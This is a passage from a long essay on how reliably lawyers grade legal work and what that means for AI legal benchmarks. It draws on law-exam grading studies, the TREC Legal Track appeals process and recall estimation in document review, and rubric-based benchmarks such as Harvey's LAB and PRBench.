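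Many of the checks also take little work. Running a word-counting program on Paxton's test data would have shown how easy the test was. Having a second lawyer review only the rejected answers takes a fraction of the work of the original grading. Reporting results separately for buyers and sellers takes no extra work once the tasks name a client.

The objection still applies to extrapolation. Guha and colleagues review the institutions that might supply the evidence and find that each lacks something. Vendors have the money and technical skill but gain from flattering results. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools in practice, but they compete with one another and have reason to keep their findings private. Academics are more independent, but confidentiality rules keep most client documents from them. Public bodies have the mandate but lack the expertise. Careful wording doesn't solve the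 problem either, because a firm deciding whether to buy a drafting tool has to predict how it will perform on the firm's own deals. If the benchmark maker declines to make that prediction, the buyer has to make it, usually with less information about how the test was built.

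## How far legal experts agree with one another

A firm that wants to predict how well a drafting tool will perform on its own deals usually starts from lawyers' grades of earlier drafts. If other lawyers would have graded those drafts very differently, the grades are a weak basis for prediction. Most evidence on how much legal graders agree comes from law school exams, because researchers can easily give many graders the same answers. Exams should also be easier to grade than contracts, since the question states all the facts and the grader often has a model solution.

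### Many professors, one contracts question

In the 1960s, professors at 16 American law schools put the same one-hour essay question in their contracts exams. Each professor supplied five answers and then graded all 80 on a five-point scale (Klein and Hart, 1968, *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*). The intraclass correlation was .58, so real differences between the essays accounted for a little over half of the variation in grades. The average of all the professors' grades was much more reliable, at .96, so a second panel of similar professors would have put the essays in almost the same order.

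Klein and Hart regarded .58 as high agreement, whereas Nagl cites the same figure as evidence that legal graders disagree. The right description depends on what the grade is for. A law student takes many exams, so one professor's quirks have a limited effect on the final record. If a benchmark maker relies on one lawyer's grade for each draft, nothing offsets that lawyer's quirks.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which takes its name from two psychologists who published it in 1910, connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability R:

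R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Adding up k grades multiplies the variance that comes from the essays by k², because all the graders respond to the same essay. It multiplies the variance that comes from the graders' errors only by k, because independent errors partly cancel. Nagl gives the number of professors as 17, so the formula predicts:

(17 × 0.58) / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96

That matches the reliability Klein and Hart reported, and 16 professors would give the same result after rounding. Solving the formula for k gives the number of graders needed for a given reliability. For a reliability of .90, k is (0.90 × 0.42) / (0.58 × 0.10), or about 6.5, so a test needs seven graders.

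Having seven lawyers grade each draft is expensive. Suppose the law firm with 40 earn-out drafts wants that reliability for each draft, and a lawyer takes half an hour to grade one, at $400 an hour. One grader would cost $8,000, three $24,000 and seven $56,000. The first two extra graders raise the reliability from .58 to .81, but the next four raise it only to .91. The firm would have to pay again for every new version of the system.

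A firm that only wants to compare two systems' average scores needs fewer graders per draft, because errors in grading individual drafts partly cancel when averaged over 40 drafts. But a strict lawyer grades all 40 strictly, so each lawyer should grade both systems' drafts to make the strictness affect both averages equally.

### One German exam, 23 graders

German law exams use a scale from 0 to 18 points, with 4 as the pass mark. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("a different grade every time"), tested how much a grade depends on who gives it. He recruited 23 graders for 15 student answers to a practice exam in administrative law about a restaurant that had lost its license. Each grader graded ten answers, so every answer got 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a suggested solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld asked them to grade as they normally would.

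The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. One answer received grades from 4 to 14. Four answers had average grades just below the pass mark, yet 27 of the 61 grades they received were passes.

The gap between the highest and lowest grade grows with the number of graders, so 6.47 points overstates how far two graders usually differ. The standard deviation of the grades for one answer averaged 1.85 points, which implies a typical difference of about two points between two graders. Hufeld calculates that only 42 percent of grades would fall within one point of an answer's average. His graders were unpaid volunteers, some perhaps grading for the first time. However, he chose them by the usual university criteria and notes that universities regularly employ first-time graders for such exams.

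Hufeld also calculated intraclass correlations for three sets of five answers, and got .62, .86 and .50. He suggests that they differ because some answers are more contested than others, but his published grades suggest another explanation. An intraclass correlation compares the differences between answers with the differences between graders, so it rises when the answers differ more in quality, even if the graders are no more consistent. The answers' average grades ranged from 3.0 to 14.1 in the set with .86, but only from 3.5 to 8.7 in the set with .50. The graders disagreed about equally in both sets, with standard deviations of about 1.8 and 2.0 points.

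In a test of AI systems, the same lawyers will appear to agree well if some of the drafts are terrible, but will get a low agreement coefficient if all the drafts come from the best available systems and are similar in quality. A benchmark should therefore also report the typical gap, in points, between two graders' scores.

### What a point scheme changes

Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, tested whether graders agree more when they have more detailed instructions. They chose 16 answers to another Munich practice exam in administrative law and paid 14 graders €8 per answer to grade them. All the graders had a model solution. Eight also had a scheme that assigned points to each step of the solution and a table for converting the total into a grade.

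The average grades of the strictest and most lenient graders were 3 points apart without the scheme and 1.94 points apart with it. Nagl reports that the spread between grades was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it. The group that used the scheme was larger, and larger groups normally produce wider ranges, so the scheme may have helped more than these figures indicate.

Martin Heidebach, who taught the course, had also graded all the answers. The average grades of the group with the scheme differed from his by 0.73 points, compared with 1.18 for the other group. This is weaker evidence that the scheme improved the grading, because Heidebach wrote the scheme and had used it for his own grades. The graders with the scheme may have agreed with him more closely only because they were applying his priorities.

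Strecker and colleagues acknowledge that detailed schemes suit some exams better than others. Public-law exams usually follow a set structure, so a scheme can give points for each part. The more an exam depends on judgment, the harder it is to divide the points in advance. An earn-out for a particular seller is closer to an exam that depends on judgment, so the improvement in Munich may not carry over.

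Graders can still disagree a good deal when they use a rubric with general criteria. For *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had people grade 45 case solutions on ten criteria, including the correctness of the result, the choice of issues and the use of the facts. People working alone wrote 15 of the solutions, people working with AI wrote 15, and AI systems wrote 15. Three graders from a pool of five reviewed each solution blind. The agreement figure excludes reviews by the people who set the tasks, since they already had a solution in mind.

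Nagl reports an intraclass correlation of .63 for a single grader. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about .84 for the average of three graders. The single-grader figure is close to the one from 1968, but the two studies used different tasks and ranges of quality, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rubric helped.

### Checking answers against a court's judgment

Lawyers agree much more closely when a court has already decided the questions. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called LEGIT from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, the family of a man who had died sued an insurance company. The top issue in the tree is whether the company must pay. The branches below cover whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and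 external accident, and further branches cover the facts. Each branch records the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

An AI system receives the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. It can score up to ten points: five for the right order, two for covering the issues in the tree, and three for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Two independent groups of Korean lawyers scored AI answers to 44 cases, and the agreement between their scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .87.

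The lawyers had an easier job than the exam graders because they only had to compare each answer with what the court had written, without deciding which issues mattered or who should win. Lee and colleagues had also removed cases in which the judge had discretion over the result, such as choosing a prison sentence between six months and two years. Lawyers would be most likely to defend different answers in those cases.

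The scoring formula can raise alpha too, because half the points depend on whether the predicted order matches the real one, and lawyers will rarely disagree about that. If half the answers get the order right, the five points for the order have a variance of 6.25. If the lawyers' marks for the issues have a standard deviation of 1.25 (a variance of 1.56), and one lawyer's issue marks are unrelated to the other's, alpha for the total score would still be about 6.25 / (6.25 + 1.56), or .80. The Korean lawyers surely agreed to some extent on the issues, but alpha for the total score doesn't show how much.

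Using a judgment as the standard also means accepting the court's mistakes. Lawyers who checked answers about the Auris earn-out against the 2024 trial ruling could have agreed almost perfectly with one another and still given marks that would have to change after the 2026 Supreme Court ruling. The method isn't available for most negotiated contracts, because no court ever examines them.

### Contract terms and deal prices

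Lawyers may not realize how much they disagree about a contract. Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson tested this in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008). They asked laypeople and judges whether contract language covered particular situations, and how many others would read it the same way. Both groups tended to overestimate how many would agree with them. A benchmark maker with the same bias could believe that a clause has a plain meaning and write the answer key without asking a second lawyer.

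Evidence on deals themselves is harder to get, but companies have tested how consistently their staff set prices. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such a test a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). In one audit, underwriters at an insurance company independently set premiums for the same cases. The median difference between two underwriters was 55 percent of their average, about the gap between $80,000 and $140,000. In another, 42 experienced investors at one firm valued a company's stock from a one-page description with financial figures, and the median difference was 41 percent.

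In the greenhouse-sensor sale, the founder's $50 million and the buyer's $40 million differ by 22 percent of their average. By the same measure, colleagues at the investment firm differed almost twice as much, although none of them was bargaining for a better price. Each audit covers only one company and measures prices, not contract drafting, but together they suggest that professionals with the same employer and the same information can disagree widely. Lawyers sorting documents for a lawsuit similarly disagree about which ones are relevant.

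### Four sources of disagreement

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, found that random error and readers' individual preferences accounted for more than half of the variability in essay grades. A test maker needs to separate the two, because careful checking can remove errors but not preferences. Grades can also differ because the grading instructions are incomplete or because some people grade everything lower than others do. The table shows how these sources of disagreement differ when two lawyers grade the same earn-out draft for the same seller.

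| Source | Example | When the lawyers grade again | When they exchange reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One lawyer overlooks the definition of profit | The grade usually changes | The lawyer corrects the grade |
| Severity | One lawyer grades every draft two points lower | The gap remains on all drafts | They see the same flaws but deduct different amounts |
| Silence in the standard | The instructions don't say how serious a missing dispute procedure is | Each usually repeats the grade | They agree once someone adds a rule |
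| Real difference of view | They prefer different standards for the buyer's effort | Each repeats the grade | Both understand the other's reasons and keep their grades |

Having each lawyer regrade the drafts, in a new order and without seeing the old grades, measures that lawyer's consistency directly. Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, notes that researchers usually estimate this consistency from the correlation between different raters, and proposes an alternative based on correlations between tests. The usual estimate can be badly wrong on contested work. Buyer's counsel and seller's counsel rank the three earn-out drafts in opposite orders, so their correlation would be −1 however consistent each of them was.

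A lawyer who grades consistently may still be stricter than others, which shows in their average grades. In Hufeld's data, two graders labeled T and U graded the same ten answers. T's average was 8.4 points and U's was 4.7. After subtracting this 3.7-point difference, their grades differ by less than three points on nine of the answers. T gave the remaining answer 11 points and U gave it 3, which leaves a gap of 4.3 points after the correction. Severity explains most of the disagreement between these two graders, but someone would have to ask them why they differed so much on that answer.

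This correction can work without every grader reading the same papers. *Calibration of Essay Readers* describes an experiment that shared papers among readers in a planned pattern, estimated each reader's severity and adjusted the scores. It concludes that the method appears cost-effective. The planning matters because if one lawyer grades all the drafts for buyers and another grades all the drafts for sellers, a low average could mean either a strict lawyer or a system that drafts poorly for that side.

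Exchanging reasons helps graders find out whether their instructions left something open. Strecker and colleagues give an example from German private law, which treats the contract to sell a thing and the transfer of ownership as separate transactions. German lawyers agree that confusing the two is a serious error, but not all would fail a student for it, so two graders can agree about the law and still disagree about the grade. The remedy is to state in advance which errors should fail an answer. Nagl's survey also offers evidence that such rules matter, since three Thai bar examiners reached an alpha of .75 where the grading rules were explicit but only .36 overall.

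Instructions can also leave out good answers that their writer didn't expect. Universität Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for graders, warns that a model solution often shows only one possible approach, and advises graders to ask the person who set the task about alternatives that many students chose. A benchmark maker can likewise ask the task's writer when several AI systems produce an answer that the rubric doesn't cover. Any new rule then has to apply to all the drafts, including those already graded.

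The lawyers should write down their grades and reasons before they talk. Nagl reports that graders move toward a grade they have already seen. A junior lawyer may also give way to a partner without being persuaded. In either case, agreement would rise without the grading getting any better. If the original grades are kept on record, the test maker can see who changed a grade and ask whether the other lawyer's reasons justified the change.

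Disagreements that remain after the discussion go to an adjudicator. In Bavaria's state exams, a third person grades the paper if the first two grades differ by three points or more; otherwise the two grades are averaged. This settles the grade but doesn't explain why the graders disagreed. For an AI test, the adjudicator should read both lawyers' reasons and decide whether each position is defensible, as German courts do when a candidate challenges a grade. This also catches a lawyer who has misunderstood the law and would make the same mistake every time they regraded the answer.

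Suppose two lawyers accept or reject 200 drafts and disagree about 40. Twelve disagreements disappear on regrading. Another 16 disappear when the lawyers agree on how serious certain flaws are and write that into the instructions. An adjudicator finds that one lawyer misread the law on four of the remaining 12 drafts and both positions are defensible on the other eight. Only those eight drafts, 4 percent of the total, should count as contested in the answer key. The test maker can accept either verdict on them or report them separately. Without these steps, the test maker would know only that the lawyers agreed 80 percent of the time.

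The procedure is expensive, but the test maker doesn't have to apply it to every draft. Having the lawyers regrade a random sample of 40 drafts shows roughly how often they contradict themselves. They need to exchange reasons only where they disagree, and the adjudicator sees only the disagreements they can't settle.

### What high agreement can miss

Even the .96 from 1968 doesn't prove that the professors were measuring legal skill. Their average grades correlated .56 with answer length and .25 with handwriting quality. Two laymen graded the essays, and their average correlated .63 with the professors'. A formula that combined answer length with the student's score on the law school admission test correlated slightly more strongly, at .68. A large part of what the professors agreed on could therefore be predicted without any knowledge of contract law.

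The professors may still have been grading the legal analysis, since longer answers may discuss more issues. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, examined 79 answers to a common contracts question and found that answers that discussed major issues and argued both sides tended to get high grades. Length may have been a reasonable sign of a good answer in a one-hour exam, since only a student with something to say could fill the pages. An AI system can produce ten fluent pages on any question in seconds, so favoring longer answers could mislead someone grading its work.

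Agreement between graders also doesn't account for other reasons a score might change. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) discusses the test and the candidates as sources of unreliability alongside the scoring. In the 1968 study, students' grades on the common question correlated .71 with their grades for the whole course, so a student could do well on one and less well on the other. Likewise, a panel of lawyers may agree perfectly about a system's draft for the sensor company, but their agreement doesn't show how well the system would draft for a medical device maker.

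Averaging more grades is also a problem when lawyers disagree on principle, because they aren't making random errors around a shared answer. Hufeld treats the average of the 15 or 16 grades as the best estimate of an answer's true grade, which makes sense if each grade is the true one plus some random error. The Spearman-Brown formula depends on a similar assumption.

Suppose ten lawyers grade a draft that measures the buyer's effort by what similar companies do. Seven think this standard is right for the seller and give the draft 8 out of 10. Three think it leaves her badly exposed and give it 2. The average is 6.2, although none of them thinks the draft deserves a 6. Asking a hundred lawyers with the same mix of views would make the average more stable but no more accurate. The average also depends partly on which lawyers the test maker invites, since an evenly split panel would have given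 the same draft a 5.

A majority vote hides the minority view, whether the lawyers give points or choose between two answers, as the law professors did in the study by Stone and colleagues. If the three lawyers who gave this draft low grades had noticed a real danger to the seller, their view would count as an error in the answer key, and a system that avoided the danger would lose points. Nagl and colleagues instead treat legal grades as a distribution of plausible expert opinions. For this draft, that would mean publishing all ten grades, seven high and three low, with the reasons for each, so that a firm with a similar client can decide which lawyers' reasons apply to its deal.

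## Document review in litigation, where the parties negotiate the standard

A benchmark can publish all ten lawyers' grades for a draft, but a company in a lawsuit must either hand each email to the other side or keep it. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The side that receives a request must search its files and produce the relevant documents, except privileged ones such as confidential advice from its lawyers.

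Traditionally, teams of lawyers read the documents and label each one relevant or not relevant. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, and software uses those labels to predict which others are relevant. The lawyers may then skip the documents that seem unlikely to be relevant. The side producing the documents often gains from reading a request narrowly, and the side requesting them from reading it broadly, so they argue about what counts as relevant and whether the search was good enough. Researchers have tested search software against lawyers' judgments on such requests since 2006, much longer than anyone has tested AI systems on drafting contracts.

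### Estimating what a search missed

The main measure of a search is its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds. Its precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Precision is easy to check by reading some of the selected documents. Recall is harder to check because it depends on documents that nobody has read.

Suppose a company produces 80,000 relevant documents and leaves 900,000 behind. A lawyer reads a random sample of 2,000 from those left behind and finds 20 relevant ones, or 1 percent. That suggests the company missed about 9,000:

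recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) = 90%

A stricter reviewer, who also counts emails that mention the subject only in passing, finds 40 relevant documents in the same sample. The estimate of missed documents doubles to 18,000, and recall falls to 80,000 / 98,000, or 82 percent. Sampling error could put the true figure under the first lawyer's standard anywhere from about 85 to 94 percent, so changing the reviewer probably matters more here than sampling error does. Each document in the sample represents 450 others, so changing one doubtful label shifts the estimate of missed documents by about 450.

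### The TREC appeals process

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which organizes shared tests of search technology. For its 2009 Legal Track, the organizers invented a securities fraud lawsuit with seven document requests. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes the test and its results.

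For each request, one senior lawyer, the "Topic Authority", decided what counted as relevant. This lawyer played the role of the producing company's counsel and could consider tactics. The TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009) explain that a broad reading makes the other side less likely to complain about missing documents, while a narrow one may let the client hold back damaging material. Each team had up to ten hours to question the lawyer by phone or email, or to ask for rulings on sample documents. The team then had to classify every email in the collection as relevant or not.

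The organizers grouped the emails by which teams had selected them and drew a random sample from each group, including the very large group that no team had selected. First-pass reviewers, mainly law students and professional document reviewers, labeled the samples using written guidelines. The teams could then see the labels and appeal any they thought were wrong, giving reasons. The organizers removed the teams' names and passed the appeals to the Topic Authority, whose ruling was final.

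The reviewers labeled 49,285 documents, counting emails and attachments separately. The teams appealed 2,976 of the labels, and the Topic Authorities overturned 2,652 of them (89 percent). They overturned 29 percent of all "relevant" labels but only 2.6 percent of "not relevant" ones.

These corrections changed some scores greatly. One request asked for documents about transactions the company had described as complying with a particular accounting standard. Teams from the University of Waterloo and the software company Clearwell Systems both worked on it.

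| Which team selected the emails | Emails in the collection | Emails in the sample | Labeled relevant before appeals | Labeled relevant after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,690 | 397 | 309 | 378 |
| Clearwell only | 1,733 | 406 | 160 | 139 |
| Waterloo only | 1,312 | 317 | 115 | 229 |
| Neither | 564,299 | 2,600 | 41 | 3 |

Each sampled email in the last row represents about 217 others. Before the appeals, 41 of these sampled emails were labeled relevant, which implied that both teams had missed about 8,900 relevant emails, and Waterloo's recall was 16 percent. After the appeals, only three were still labeled relevant, which implied about 650 missed emails, and Waterloo's recall was 67 percent. Correcting the last row alone would have raised Waterloo's recall to 57 percent. On a request about destroying documents, the recall of H5, a commercial team, rose from 14 to 76 percent.

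The appeals also changed which team did better. Clearwell was slightly ahead on recall before them, at 18 percent, but finished behind Waterloo, at 58 percent. That is unusual for tests of search systems. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* reports that, in Ellen Voorhees's work, the ranking of systems generally stayed much the same when different people labeled the documents, even though they often disagreed. The TREC result involves only two teams and one request, but it shows that a benchmark maker can't assume the ranking will hold when a few labels affect the scores so much.

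The process relied on the teams to find the mistakes, and they didn't all try equally hard. On this request, Waterloo appealed about three-quarters of its disagreements with the reviewers, and Clearwell appealed about one-eighth. Across all the submissions, teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements improved their scores more, with a correlation of .86. Hedin and colleagues point out that a team with a good understanding of the lawyer's standard would be better at both searching and appealing. But a team has no reason to appeal a wrong label that agrees with its own answer, so errors in its favor can survive. On another request, one team filed no appeals and the other only a few, and the organizers concluded that the scores were unreliable.

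Another part of the 2009 test had no appeals. For one request in that part, the estimated number of relevant documents was about 26,400 based on reviewers' labels, compared with 95 based on earlier labels. Most of the new estimate came from three documents, each representing about 8,000 others. When the organizers read those three, all appeared to be irrelevant.

### Whether reviewers make mistakes or hold different opinions

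Companies have long relied on lawyers' review in real cases, although lawyers often disagree about the same documents. In *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) re-examined documents that 225 attorneys had reviewed for a Justice Department request. Two new teams of reviewers relabeled a sample, and two companies ran their software on the documents. The new teams agreed with each other on 70.2 percent of the sample. One team agreed with the original review on 75.5 percent, and the other on 72.0 percent. The study concluded that the software was no less accurate than the human reviewers.

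*Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010), from Herbert Roitblat's company OrcaTec, concludes that if having attorneys review documents is reasonable, so is using any system that does as well. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats human review as the gold standard. But when most documents are irrelevant, it is easy to agree with reviewers often. According to OrcaTec (2011), one of the new teams marked 24.2 percent of the sample relevant. A program that marked every document irrelevant would have found no relevant documents, yet agreed with that team on 75.8 percent of the sample, slightly more than the original attorneys did.

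Barnett and Godjevac found similar disagreement in 2011, when seven teams reviewed the same 28,000 documents. All seven agreed on only 43 percent of them, marking 9 percent relevant and 34 percent not relevant. Some people in the field concluded from such results that relevance is a matter of opinion, so nobody can say that one review is more accurate than another.

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, tested that conclusion. They first showed that people can disagree widely about a question with a definite answer. They asked eleven experts, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, which of 25 letter T's were taller than wide, without a ruler. The height and width of every T differed by more than 5 percent, so a ruler would have settled each case. Yet some pairs of experts agreed on as few as 12 percent of the letters, and individual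 accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent.

They then read a sample of the documents whose TREC labels the Topic Authorities had overturned. They judged that the Topic Authority was clearly right on nearly 90 percent of them and clearly wrong on about 5 percent. Only about 5 percent were arguable, meaning that a reasonable person could label them either way. Grossman and Cormack had expected many of the documents to be arguable, as they should have been if relevance were mostly a matter of opinion.

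Their examples make the result easier to believe. On the request about destroying documents, a first-pass reviewer had marked an email relevant because it contained the phrase "rip it to shreds", which was only a figure of speech. An email about deleting spare copies of a credit list was harder, because it wasn't clear whether deleting duplicates counts as destruction. Maura Grossman, the Topic Authority for this request, had ruled the email irrelevant, but she called it relevant when she judged it again without seeing her earlier ruling. She judged ten documents again in this way, all of them ones on which Gordon Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. She firmly repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable.

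Grossman and Cormack estimate that about 0.45 percent of the labeled documents were arguable. That figure is low partly because most of the documents were plainly irrelevant. About 220 documents were arguable, compared with roughly 4,900 that were finally labeled relevant, so the share could be several percent among documents that matter to a case. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they were not independent, because Grossman had ruled on some of the appeals and Cormack had taken part in the 2009 test. They published the documents so that others could check their judgments.

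The study gives good evidence that reviewers often misapply a written standard. It gives much less evidence about whether lawyers would agree on the standard itself, because the Topic Authority had already settled many of the contested points. For example, under the guidelines for a request about football gambling, jokes about football counted only if they mentioned a particular player, team or game. Another lawyer could reasonably have included all such jokes or none. Each request had only one Topic Authority, so the study can't show how much two senior lawyers would have differed. Someone who thinks relevance is subjective could accept every result and still argue that the guidelines themselves are a matter of opinion.

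Later disputes are also about what to measure. In 2020, *Humans Against the Machines* argued that lawyers should review what the software selects. Grossman and Cormack (2021) objected that the article's conclusions rested on a material error, and cited research showing that such screening raises precision but lowers recall. Suppose the software selects 10,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant, and misses another 2,000 relevant ones. If lawyers then remove 1,500 irrelevant documents and, by mistake, 800 relevant ones, precision rises from 80 to 94 percent and recall falls from 80 to 72 percent. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), consultants who advise law firms on such technology, replied that attorney review significantly improves a production. In this example, the producing side might agree, since it hands over fewer irrelevant documents, but the requesting side loses 800 documents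 it was entitled to see.

### The test in the broiler chicken case

Courts can't wait for researchers to settle such disputes. In the 2016 Illinois lawsuit *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, buyers accused chicken producers of colluding to limit supply. CloudNine, a discovery company, reports that the judge appointed Grossman as special master, an expert who helps the parties resolve disputes about documents. Gilbert (2018) then ordered a procedure for searching the documents and checking the results.

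A party that used technology-assisted review had to name its software and describe how it would train the software and control quality. The other side could object or suggest training documents. Once the producing party believed its search was complete, it had to draw 3,000 documents at random: 500 that the review had found relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded without anyone reading them. A lawyer who knew the case then labeled all 3,000 in one mixed set, without seeing the earlier labels or which group a document came from. A party whose reviewers had read everything had to pass the same kind of test, with a sample of 500 documents they had accepted and 2,500 they had rejected.

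Suppose a company's review marks 100,000 documents relevant, its lawyers reject 50,000, and its software excludes 900,000. The table shows how to estimate recall from the samples.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 400 of 500 | 80,000 |
| Rejected by lawyers | 50,000 | 20 of 500 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by software | 900,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 9,000 |

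Recall is 80,000 / 91,000, or 88 percent. The order describes recall of around 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't make it a pass mark. The parties also had to consider what the missed documents contained. Forty copies of a newsletter would matter little, while one email proposing to cut production might justify another search. If the parties couldn't agree, the special master decided, and either side could then go to the court.

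The procedure gives the producing side an advantage, because its own lawyer can label the sample. The requesting side receives a list of all 3,000 labels, but it receives copies of only the missed documents that this lawyer considers relevant and not privileged. A lawyer who reads the request narrowly will find fewer missed documents, which raises the recall estimate and keeps the requesting side from seeing the disputed documents. The requesting side would be better protected if a neutral lawyer relabeled some of the documents.

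Because the test checks a sample of the software's results and not how it reached them, parties could use the same calculation for a review by a large language model.

### What carries over to drafting and advice

Some deal work is similar enough to document review that the same methods apply. If an AI system searches 5,000 contracts for terms that let a customer terminate after a change of control, a lawyer can read a sample of the contracts it did not flag and estimate its recall. Each contract still gets a yes-or-no label, although lawyers may disagree about a few unusual clauses.

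A test of drafting can set its standard the way TREC did. For the 40 earn-out drafts, the law firm could name one senior lawyer to act for the seller, write down that lawyer's guidance and let the system's developer ask questions before the test. The developer could then appeal a rejected draft, and the senior lawyer would rule without knowing which system wrote it.

The firm should also review the drafts that its lawyers accepted, because reviewing only the rejected ones can only raise the score, as it did earlier from 31 accepted drafts to 36. TREC's reviewers made mistakes in both directions, and lawyers grading drafts probably do too. If the third lawyer also read the 31 accepted drafts and rejected three, the total would fall from 36 to 33, or from 90 percent to 82.5 percent.

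Other parts of the method depend on having thousands of similar items with a simple label. A few arguable emails hardly affect precision when they are among hundreds found relevant in a sample, but one arguable draft out of 40 changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. An appeal about an email only has to settle whether the request covers it, while the answer to an appeal about an earn-out may depend on one seller's circumstances, so the ruling may be wrong for the next seller.

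Recall is also hard to define for advice. A lawyer can sample a company's unread emails, but there is no complete list of the risks that a good adviser would have raised about the sale of the sensor company. A benchmark maker has to write a rubric to measure what the advice left out, so the recall figure depends on who writes the rubric.

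## Benchmarks graded with expert-written rubrics

Benchmark makers can get a complete list of a deal's risks by inventing the deal. Because they write the documents, they know which problems the documents contain and can write a rubric that covers all of them. Harvey did this on a large scale for its Legal Agent Benchmark, and other organizations have published legal benchmarks with thousands of expert-written criteria since late 2025. Scores on these benchmarks depend on how the makers wrote the criteria and how they combine the verdicts on individual criteria into one number.

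### A deal review with 57 criteria

Grupen and colleagues describe one of Harvey's tasks, in which a buyer plans to pay $458 million for all the shares of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. A partner asks for a report on change-of-control provisions, the contract terms that give the other party new rights when a company changes owners. The AI system gets a folder with eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. It has to find the provisions, rate how serious each one is, recommend what to do about it and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

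The folder contains nine planted legal issues, and the rubric has 57 criteria. Each issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion checks whether the memo reports that a license called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others check whether the memo adds up the total financial exposure and reconciles the contracts' different definitions of a change of control.

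Anyone can check the Pinnacle criterion by reading the license. Severity ratings are more open to argument. One lawyer might call the loss of exclusivity a high risk, while another who expects the other party to waive the term might call it medium. A pass-or-fail criterion has to require one rating or accept both.

The full benchmark covers 24 practice areas and has about 60 criteria per task. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that Harvey has put the code and part of the data online. Harvey started from real matters that practicing lawyers had handled and divided them into the jobs a partner would give an associate. It also built a system for generating documents and scenarios, which helped it produce a large number of tasks.

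Planting the issues lets graders measure what a memo left out. However, a real data room may also contain risks that nobody planted, and the rubric gives no credit for finding them.

Grupen and colleagues defend Harvey's all-pass rule by pointing out that a missed risk may force the deal team to redo its analysis, or may surface only after the deal closes. That is a good argument for failing a memo that misses one of the nine issues. It is weaker for other failures, since Harvey's criteria also cover details such as formatting choices. A memo that finds all nine issues but omits one dollar figure fails, just like a memo that overlooks a whole contract.

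### PRBench and Legal Research Bench

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, scores answers differently. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, with 19,356 criteria. The tasks are questions that professionals or their clients might put to a chatbot, including some about negotiation and deal strategy. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10. Negative weights penalize faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the answer, divided by the sum of the rubric's positive weights. If the positive criteria are worth 10, 7 and 3 points, an answer that meets the first and last but has a fault worth −5 scores (10 + 3 − 5) / 20, or 0.40.

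To check the rubrics, experts who hadn't written the task marked "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion, depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. This shows that experts usually accept a criterion they are shown, but not that they would have written the same list, weighted the criteria the same way or given the same answer the same grade. For example, a buyer's lawyer might accept "defines the buyer's duties" as a fair criterion for an earn-out and still disagree with the seller's lawyer about whether a particular draft defines them well.

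When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best score on the legal tasks was 0.50, or 0.37 on the harder half. Scale AI now lists Muse Spark 1.3 first on the legal tasks, with 61.2 out of 100. Newer models don't always score higher, though. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1, while its much older GPT-5 Pro scores 49.9. The newer model may really be worse at these questions, or it may answer in a style that earns fewer points under these rubrics. The total scores don't show which, but comparing the models criterion by criterion could.

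*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions whose answers lawyers could agree on. Fifteen practicing attorneys, averaging 15 years of experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law. In a published example, a trucking company in Virginia leases refrigerated trailers that break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The trucking company asks whether it can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers. Virginia's lease statute requires it to keep paying, so the question has a definite answer. If the company had asked what new terms to propose to the finance company, good lawyers could have given different advice.

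Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this choice excludes strategy, negotiation and "drafting choices with no single correct answer". The benchmark therefore avoids most contested answers. Even so, three attorneys who checked the same answers against the same criteria reached an average kappa of only .64.

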